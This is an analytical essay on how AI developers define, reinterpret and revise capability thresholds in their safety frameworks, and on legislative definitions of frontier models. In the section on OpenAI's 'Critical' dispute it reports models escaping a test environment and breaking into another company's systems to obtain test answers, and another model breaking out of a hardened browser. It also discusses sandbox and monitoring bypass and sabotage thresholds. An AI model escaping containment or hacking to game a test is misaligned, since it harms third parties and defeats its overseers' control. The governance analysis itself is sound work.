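On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. Both rulings concerned how the government may treat a supplier, so neither court had to decide which weapons are fully autonomous.

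OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon bars the use of the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The directive requires appropriate human judgment rather than human control over each attack, so this clause may restrict very little. OpenAI said the contract referred to the policies in force when it was signed. If so, the Pentagon can't loosen the clause by revising the directive, just as motor manufacturers couldn't change the law on small motors by revising their own publication.

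### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

OpenAI's safety framework once had a single category called "Model Autonomy". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split it into three: the ability to speed up AI research, "long-range autonomy", and the ability to survive and replicate. OpenAI set capability thresholds only for the first and made the other two "research categories", saying it did not yet understand those threats well enough. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for the ability to survive and replicate.

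Long-range autonomy means being able to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to cause a serious threat, such as a cyberattack. This definition combines the first scale with a level of skill, but OpenAI did not specify a number of hours or steps.

The missing number became important on February 5, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. In the framework's table, the risks column for that level warns that a model able to bypass OpenAI's sandboxing or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to track all other risks. The safeguards column requires protections against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment", but doesn't mention autonomy.

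In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had recently realized the wording was "ambiguous". It had meant to require those protections only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It also wrote that its internal monitoring checked activity only after the fact, which would not be enough for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment.

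The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance" and that proxy tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove this, since an earlier and weaker model had already led benchmarks for autonomous tasks. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

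The text offers some support for each side. In OpenAI's favour, OpenAI selects safeguards by first identifying how a risk could arise, and the framework links this risk to long-range autonomy. But the framework separately calls for a misalignment safeguards report on any High model with long-range autonomy, so a cyber requirement that also depended on long-range autonomy would add little.

The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a developer can use to argue that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. OpenAI could therefore have included the model's limited autonomy in a safety case, but instead used it as a reason not to make one.

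One outside reader had noticed the problem ten months earlier. The April 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added "probably". That suggests the ambiguity was real and that OpenAI had time to fix it.

The framework's fault was therefore ambiguity, which one more sentence in the safeguards column would have removed. But OpenAI's reading makes the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which is vague. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer.

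The other evidence in the system card is mixed. A US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress on hard security problems after tens of hours, and OpenAI's own tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But Irregular, a security company, found that the model sometimes gave up or asked for hints despite its instructions, so testers had to restart it. The model also solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios.

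When the evidence is this mixed, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. If it had applied the same standard to long-range autonomy, it would probably have had to require the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework. Instead, it treated the lack of evidence for autonomy as enough reason not to require them.

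The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. OpenAI promised clearer wording in future versions, and in August eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a new version. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* classifies the episode as evasion. OpenAI's reading could be an honest account of what the company meant, and it makes some sense, because a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to sabotage its developer. But OpenAI announced that reading in the same document it used to justify releasing the model. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, partly to discourage drafters from taking advantage of the ambiguity.

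### The dispute over "Critical"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another AI company's systems to get the answers to a test. Safety advocates asked whether the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in the framework, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

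- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that the models qualified on a plain reading. But he told Fortune that the wording left room for dispute (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, 2026). "Of all severity levels" might require a model to show that it can exploit the most severe flaws, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system, or it could mean that flaws of any severity count. That phrase is ambiguous, and the words "many" and "hardened" are vague.

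The second condition doesn't depend on severity, so answering Johnston's question wouldn't settle the dispute. The condition also seems to assume that a person gives the model an attack to carry out, but these models chose to attack another company while trying to do well on a test. A literal reader could say the condition doesn't apply, although a model that picks its own victim is surely more worrying than one that waits for instructions.

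OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models were Critical and said it would publish a technical report after a review. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) stated that the company had assessed earlier models as High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. The statement didn't name the other model, which was unreleased and more capable.

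In the same statement, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, a newer model that had not been involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on September 1. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and, in a separate test, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. This is close to the deep access that Johnston had mentioned, so outsiders now have one clear case to compare later models with, though they can't tell from it how much less would have been enough.

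The July incident also weakened OpenAI's earlier argument about autonomy, because the models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were, now that long-range autonomy was no longer in doubt.

### Task length as a replacement

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has a measure that could replace phrases like "long-range". The group times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model would complete in half its attempts. METR reported in March 2025 that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

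In February 2026 METR estimated that GPT-5.2, a predecessor of GPT-5.3-Codex, had a 50% horizon of about 6.6 hours. Its first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, published the same month, was 14.5 hours. If OpenAI had defined long-range autonomy as a 50% horizon of four hours, GPT-5.2 would probably have passed the threshold, and OpenAI would have struggled to argue that GPT-5.3-Codex fell below it.

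If better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with less compute, a time-horizon threshold would still cover that model, unlike a compute limit.

However, a threshold also has to specify a success rate. Let *h* be the 50% horizon, *t* the time a task takes a person, and *p* the model's chance of success. The curve METR fits to its results can be written as

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)*ᵏ*,

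where *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, METR estimated a horizon of about an hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, which makes *k* about 1. The table applies that value to an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 144 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
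| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The right success rate depends on the purpose of the rule. An attacker who can try again after each failure may need only 10%, while a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised may need 99%. If a law limited "time horizon" without naming the rate, these two readings of the limit would differ almost 900-fold.

Measurement is harder for the most capable models. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks. An assessor could not have told from that interval whether the model exceeded a 24-hour limit. The problem gets worse as models improve, until someone writes longer tasks, and timing people on tasks that take weeks is slow and expensive. A rule could apply whenever the upper end of the interval passes the limit, which would err on the side of caution and give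 developers a reason to pay for better tests.

Despite its name, the time horizon doesn't measure how long a model can run unaided. A model might take one hour to finish a task that takes a person 16 hours, or work on it for a week and fail. METR's tasks also have clear goals that a computer can usually score, and no defenders try to stop the model. OpenAI could fairly have said that success on such tasks doesn't prove a model can run a cyberattack, and the multi-stage scenarios that GPT-5.3-Codex failed would have supported that argument.

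For long-range autonomy, a threshold that states a time horizon, a success rate and the version of the tests would still be much better than "long-horizon". Approvals, permissions and the time available to intervene need separate limits, which a company can check from an agent's settings and logs. An agent that pays invoices does work that takes a clerk a few minutes, so no plausible time-horizon threshold would cover it, however much money it could send.

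## How AI companies have rewritten their own capability thresholds

When OpenAI found its framework ambiguous in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, it announced its interpretation without changing the text. A company can also revise the text, as Anthropic has done eight times with its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Anthropic keeps the old versions and a changelog online, so outsiders can follow how its thresholds for autonomy and AI research have changed.

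| Version | Threshold | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | 50% success on a list of tasks related to self-replication | Stronger safeguards, or a pause until they are ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Self-replication becomes a checkpoint; new threshold for AI research | More testing at the checkpoint, stronger safeguards at the threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels for AI research: replacing an entry-level researcher, and dramatically speeding up progress | Different safeguards at each level |
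| 3.0, February 2026 | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | Planned safeguards and outside review; delay only in some circumstances |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Twice the rate of progress expected without AI, or replacement of the whole research staff | As in 3.0 |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest rate seen before AI contributed much | As in 3.0 |

### From self-replication to AI research

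Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards (ASL-3) for a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Version 2.0 turned the self-replication threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but it no longer had to apply those safeguards automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and had since decided that self-replication at the level it first considered didn't call for ASL-3.

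That explanation is believable, because a model can pass half of a list of programming and hacking exercises without being able to earn money, rent computers and evade people who want to shut it down. But the revision also removed an automatic duty while models were getting better at such exercises.

Version 2.0 also replaced fixed tests with an "affirmative case", which required Anthropic to argue that each model was far enough from every threshold. This was stricter in one way, because a company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold has failed to make its case. Anthropic applied that principle in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a weapons threshold. But the change also made the standard harder for outsiders to check. They can compare a score with a published pass mark, but "far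 enough" is vague and Anthropic judges whether a model meets it.

On the policy's updates page, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1.0:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without changing the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step.
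- Tests in one area weren't designed to establish the required safety buffer, a gap of 6 times in effective compute between a model that raised the alarm and a dangerous one.

Anthropic judged that these lapses had not made its models much less safe. It responded to the first partly by doubling the interval between tests. It responded to the last by dropping the fixed buffer, because nobody could yet predict capabilities precisely enough to measure one. A rule that no one can follow does need changing, but a company that relaxes rules it has failed to meet will look more compliant without having become more careful.

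In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy split its AI research threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It reached the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, which the 2025 versions defined as two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 rate in a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year over that period, so the threshold was growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year.

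In version 2.1, Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that reached the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

### One threshold instead of two

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower level, but said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both levels with one that resembled the old upper level, so the policy no longer required Anthropic to determine whether a model had crossed the lower one.

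Anthropic lost less by this than it first appears. The lower level mainly required the company to identify the risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised to write such reports for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached that level. Version 3.0 added a separate threshold for AI systems that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, for example by tampering with the training of their successors. That threshold requires only "moderate" capacity for autonomous action, so it covers much of the danger the lower level was meant to address.

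But the new text did remove a clear intermediate step on the way to automated research. It says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties, and version 3.4 repeats that sentence without adding any.

Version 3.0 also dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic still commits to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the AI research threshold:

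1. Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then at least match their overall reduction in risk.

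Neither commitment applies if Anthropic has a narrow lead over a rival with weak safeguards, although that is when a pause would have the greatest downsides and an explicit promise would matter most. Nor does either apply if Anthropic doesn't know enough about its rivals, which it admits in the policy will often be true. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it may still pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, but this leaves the decision open.

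### Three definitions of double

Since February 2026 Anthropic has defined the AI research threshold in three ways. All three use the idea of doubling the rate of AI progress, but they compare progress with different baselines:

- **Version 3.0** applies when Anthropic determines that a model could "compress" two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.
- **Version 3.1** applies when progress is double what Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI. It must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, in a way that "could" lead to still faster progress.
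- **Version 3.4** adds a second baseline. Progress must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Further acceleration must now seem "likely".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains the arithmetic in a footnote. If developers use 3 times as much compute each year and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 9-fold. Two such years produce 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth, so a company that gets there in one year has doubled its rate of progress. In general, if effective compute grows by a factor of *G* in a year and the baseline is *B*,

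rate relative to the baseline = ln *G* / ln *B*,

and a doubling means that *G* = *B*².

Suppose 9-fold was both the average from 2018 to 2024 and the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. Suppose also that the models can't yet replace Anthropic's whole research staff, which would cross the threshold under versions 3.1 and 3.4 by itself. Consider three possible years:

- **Case A:** Effective compute grows 81-fold, plausibly because of AI, and further acceleration is likely.
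- **Case B:** It grows 9-fold, but would have grown only 3-fold without AI, perhaps because chips were scarce.
- **Case C:** AI makes researchers twice as productive, and effective compute grows 15-fold. Without AI it would have grown 9-fold.

| Case | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| B | Probably not crossed | Crossed, if further acceleration is possible | Not crossed |
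| C | Unclear | Not crossed | Not crossed |

On the most natural reading of version 3.0, Case B fails because 9-fold growth equals only one year of historical progress. Under version 3.1 the baseline is 3-fold, and 3² is 9, so the rate has doubled. Version 3.4 restores the comparison with historical progress as an additional test, which Case B fails.

Whether Case C crosses the threshold depends on what version 3.0 meant by compressing progress. Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which Case C does. If it meant doubling overall progress, Case C falls well short, because progress increases by a factor of about 1.2 (ln 15 / ln 9). Version 3.1 settled this by specifying overall progress.

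That clarification was useful because higher productivity doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. Researchers who write code faster still wait for experiments to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that speeding up research labour fourfold would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. In the example above, growth would then be 9^1.75, or about 47-fold, which is still below the threshold.

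Productivity is also hard to measure. In July, METR (2026) examined what an eightfold increase in code output at Anthropic could mean. In one scenario, researchers write code at least 23 times as fast but spend much less time on it. In another, they write it 4.2 times as fast but spend nearly twice as much time on it.

On its updates page, Anthropic called the changes in version 3.1 minor and said they did not significantly change the policy's substance. The changelog, however, mentions "some substantive changes" to the AI research threshold. Case B supports the changelog, because the facts in that case probably fall outside the threshold in version 3.0 but can cross the one in version 3.1.

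In July, Anthropic removed Case B in version 3.4. It explained that the threshold should capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may well continue at the same rate. That explanation is reasonable while the slowdown lasts, but if chips became plentiful again the following year, the same AI contribution could abruptly accelerate progress. A company that hadn't yet treated the threshold as crossed would then have less time to prepare.

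The result also depends on the baseline, which the policy doesn't fix at 9-fold. With Anthropic's earlier estimate of 35-fold growth a year for 2018 to 2024, Case A no longer crosses version 3.0's threshold, because 81-fold growth is only about 1.2 years of progress at that rate. The baseline can also change in the two later versions. If a spending boom would have produced 27-fold growth without AI's help, they require 27², or 729-fold. Anthropic will also find it harder to estimate what would have happened without AI with each year that AI contributes to research.

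### How close Anthropic's models are

Anthropic has not declared this threshold crossed. Five days after version 3.1 took effect, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged that the model's gains exceeded the previous trend, but attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It also judged that the model was not close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. In July, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.

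The company bases its judgement about staff partly on a test. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company gives models problems its own researchers have already diagnosed, leaving out those that Mythos Preview solves reliably. It thinks a model that scored about 85% could fully replace research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and an unreleased internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. The remaining gap is large enough to be reassuring for now. But older tests are no longer useful, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because the best models can already do nearly all the tasks.

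The other half of the threshold, the rate of progress, is much closer to being met. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version that METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

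In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. This criticism was milder than METR's (2026) finding in May that Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

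A second METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured progress directly, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

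The choice of baseline matters a lot here. If the earlier rate is 1, the increase is 0.9, of which 80%, or 0.72, comes from AI. Without AI, progress would then have been about 1.18 times the earlier rate, so actual progress is only about 1.6 times (1.9 / 1.18) what it would have been. By this rough calculation, if AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier rate to double the rate expected without AI. That is inside METR's confidence interval but near the top. But AI already helped with some research in the earlier period, so the true baseline without AI may be lower and the threshold closer.

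Who has the burden of proof may matter more than how precisely the threshold is defined. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. Under versions 3.0 to 3.4, the AI research threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is. A company that privately thinks it may plausibly have passed a factor of two could not easily have shown, under the older rule, that its model was far enough away. Under the current rule, it can truthfully say that it hasn't determined that the threshold is met.

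The September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which still cited version 3.4, again rated the risk from automated research as low, and Anthropic described acceleration as in line with existing trends. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, four days after METR's two reports, and again concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusions on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment, but cited METR's estimate in objecting to the threshold decision. METR's figures make a confident denial hard to justify, though they don't establish that the threshold has been crossed.

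In its August report, Anthropic called the threshold a "potential early warning" and described the acute danger as growth in effective compute of between 1,000-fold and 10-billion-fold within a year. With a 9-fold baseline, doubling the pace of progress means 81-fold growth, which leaves some room for a warning before the danger becomes acute. With the old 35-fold baseline, it means about 1,200-fold growth, which is within the range Anthropic considers acute.

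### Correction or loosening

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea of these policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, defends the changes as corrections. He argues that the first thresholds were guesses about systems that didn't exist yet, and that some were poor. He also argues that the pause commitment gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have stopped development. Williams and Freund, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, also take this incentive seriously. On this view, companies may assess their models more candidly if crossing a threshold has milder consequences.

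Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, and other critics think companies gradually loosened their rules as models approached the thresholds. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the laboratory will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects laboratories to act cautiously if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold. He accepts that rules can sometimes be relaxed, but wants stronger justification when a decision is pending, because people in a hurry to release a model tend to rationalise.

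The timing partly supports the critics. Anthropic published Version 2.2, which no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, on May 14, 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model. It removed the lower AI research level two weeks after calling it hard to assess. But Anthropic now releases models so often that almost any revision would fall close to a release, and teams usually discover a bad definition when they try to apply it.

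Several changes made the policy cover more or gave outsiders more to check. Version 2.0 added the first AI research threshold, version 3.0 added regular Risk Reports, and version 3.1 brought Case B within the threshold, at least for three months. We would expect few changes like these if every change had been a loosening in disguise.

In May 2026, version 3.3 changed a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, raising the capability a model must have but lowering the damage it must enable. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" attackers cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now covers models that could stand in for one of the few hundred or so leading specialists such a project would otherwise need, and the damage only has to be comparable to COVID-19. The new text also describes the attackers and compares their abilities with what the best AI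 models of 2023 could offer. Mowshowitz worries that it leaves out routes to a weapon that don't involve replacing an expert. The new threshold is still easier to apply, and its 2023 baseline is fixed.

The changes to the definitions therefore look mostly like corrections, though some came at convenient times. It is harder to defend the changes to what happens when a threshold is crossed. In 2023, crossing one could oblige Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors did. Now it mostly obliges the company to carry out plans it has already announced, publish its reasoning and let outsiders review it. This might lead to more candour, for the reasons Karnofsky gives, and the Risk Reports do disclose a good deal. But the public version of the August report expressed less doubt than the private one about the most important figure, even though admitting that doubt would have had very few consequences.

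### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI changed its thresholds for AI research more abruptly. Its original *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, rated models from low to critical in several categories. A model could reach the critical level for autonomy by doing AI research without human help, for example by finding and confirming a method that doubled compute efficiency. The 2025 version split up the autonomy category, dropped the two lower ratings and stopped tracking persuasion.

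In that version, a model is High in self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement (such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

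The fixed 2024 baseline helps because researchers who have grown used to AI assistance can't treat last year's assistant as normal, and OpenAI doesn't have to guess how fast progress would be without AI. But requiring the same progress in a fifth of the time is a far more demanding test than Anthropic's doubling. If baseline growth is 9-fold a year, five times that rate is 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold a year. OpenAI's duty to halt development at the Critical level is stronger than anything Anthropic now promises unilaterally, but by this measure it would apply much later, and only after months of such progress, unless OpenAI had already recognised the model as a superhuman scientist.

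Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has changed in similar ways. The first version, from May 2024, had an autonomy threshold for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented computers. The company removed that threshold in February 2025. All three companies demoted or dropped self-replication as a threshold within about six months. They may have all concluded that their early guess was wrong, or each may have found the change easier to justify because the others were making it. The texts alone don't show which.

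The numbers in Google's research threshold also changed. In 2024 it gave the example of a model that made algorithms improve 3 times as fast. The September 2025 version instead refers to AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example 2 times as fast. The first number measures algorithmic improvement alone and the second measures overall progress, so going from 3 to 2 doesn't necessarily make the threshold stricter. Suppose again that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3-fold a year, which makes overall progress 9-fold. If algorithms improve three times as fast, they become 3³, or 27, times as efficient in a year. Multiplied by the 3-fold growth in compute, this gives 81-fold, or 9², which is exactly double the original rate of progress. In that case the two thresholds are equally strict. If algorithms normally account for less than half of progress, the new threshold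 is harder to reach.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

A company can also leave its thresholds unchanged and decide that a model is outside the class they cover. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

GPT-4.1 was much better at some tasks than GPT-4o, which had received a system card the year before. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 solved about 55% of the problems on a test of fixing real software faults, compared with 33% for GPT-4o. In May, Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, said the new model added no new ways of interacting with it and didn't surpass o3 in intelligence. OpenAI also published some basic safety results for GPT-4.1.

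Heidecke's argument makes sense for setting priorities. If a company has thoroughly tested a stronger model, a weaker one is unlikely to have a dangerous ability that the stronger one lacks. But the argument makes "frontier" depend on the best model at the time. A company could release a series of ever more capable models, each slightly behind its best, and never have to publish a system card for any of them. The last of these models might be far more dangerous than the one that first seemed to need a system card.

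OpenAI's own use of "frontier" wasn't consistent either. In February 2025 it published a system card for GPT-4.5, then its largest model, which initially described GPT-4.5 as not a frontier model. OpenAI later removed that line. After publishing that card, OpenAI gave the same description of another model as its reason for not publishing a system card for it.

An earlier promise was ambiguous enough to leave room for this. In July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House they would publish reports on significant new models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". The text listed GPT-4 among its examples but didn't give a date for "current", which would have removed the ambiguity. If the word meant July 2023, the promise covered GPT-4.1, which was clearly more powerful than GPT-4, but if it meant the day of each release, OpenAI could argue that the promise didn't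 apply because it already had stronger models.

California's SB 53 has taken part of this decision away from companies. Since January 2026, it has required a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever the company calls it. A smaller model can perform as well as last year's best and still fall below that threshold, in which case its developer decides whether to publish a report.

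## Ways of drawing a line that resist drift

SB 53 misses small, capable models because it defines a frontier model by compute alone. Drafters could add a second test, compare models with one another, regulate companies rather than models, or let officials add and remove cases. Each design prevents some kinds of drift, but most make another kind easier.

### Two tests joined by "or" or by "and"

California tried both combinations in SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The version that passed the state Senate in May covered a model if it met either of two conditions:

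1. Its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.
2. Its training took enough operations that people could reasonably expect it to perform about as well as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024, or better, on common benchmarks.

Critics worried that the second condition would cover smaller models over time, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Wiener removed that condition in June. The California Legislature's amended *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model only if it exceeded 10²⁶ operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. The final bill kept both requirements for newly trained models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

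*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that joining two tests with "or" guards against missing dangerous models, while joining them with "and" guards against covering harmless ones. Compared with using one test alone, an "or" can only add models and an "and" can only remove them. Suppose each test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly covers 10% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent. A rule that covers models meeting either test would then miss 4% of dangerous models and wrongly cover 19% of harmless ones. A rule that requires both would miss 36% of dangerous models and wrongly cover 1% of harmless ones.

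| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---:|---:|
| One test alone | 20% | 10% |
| Either test ("or") | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
| Both tests ("and") | 1 − 0.8² = 36% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |

If a rule covers models that meet either of two tests, it misses a dangerous model only when both tests do, whereas a rule that requires both tests misses the model when either one does. The difference is smaller in practice because tests often err on the same models. A distilled model, for example, takes little compute and therefore costs little, so tests of compute and cost could both miss it.

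The "and" also weakened the bill's provision for updating the compute limit. From 2027 a state agency could have changed that limit, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million. At the prices used earlier for New York's cost floor, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the agency had lowered the limit to 10²⁵ because smaller models had become dangerous, the bill would still have missed every new model below 7.2 × 10²⁵. As with New York's cost floor, cheaper computing would have widened that gap. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an official analysis of the bill, acknowledged that legislators might have to revisit the cost floor. It also presented the floor as a reassurance to small developers, because only the legislature could lower it.

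The May version had a different problem. As far as outsiders know, no 2024 model had passed 10²⁶ operations, so developers would have had to estimate how well such a model would have performed, then decide how close counted as "similar". The fixed date still helped, because it kept the standard from rising as models improved. A list of tests and scores from 2024 would also have kept the standard fixed, without making developers guess.

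### Lines that move with the leaders

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Relative thresholds avoid this by comparing each model with the best models of its time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous abilities, every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum, an industry body, made the definition broad so that more companies could contribute to its work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition to decide which developers need outside audits, but applies it to whole AI systems as well as models.

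This approach suits rules about unfamiliar risks. Nobody has to predict how much compute next year's models will need, and a small model counts if it performs well enough. But which models count depends on how fast the best ones improve. Suppose the best widely used model scores 50 on some index in January 2027 and 60 a year later. In January 2028, a new model that scores 55 is a frontier model because it beats the best score from a year earlier. If progress then stops, a new model in January 2029 has to score above 60 to count, and there may be no such model. The duties would then no longer apply to models that are more dangerous than the ones they covered a year earlier.

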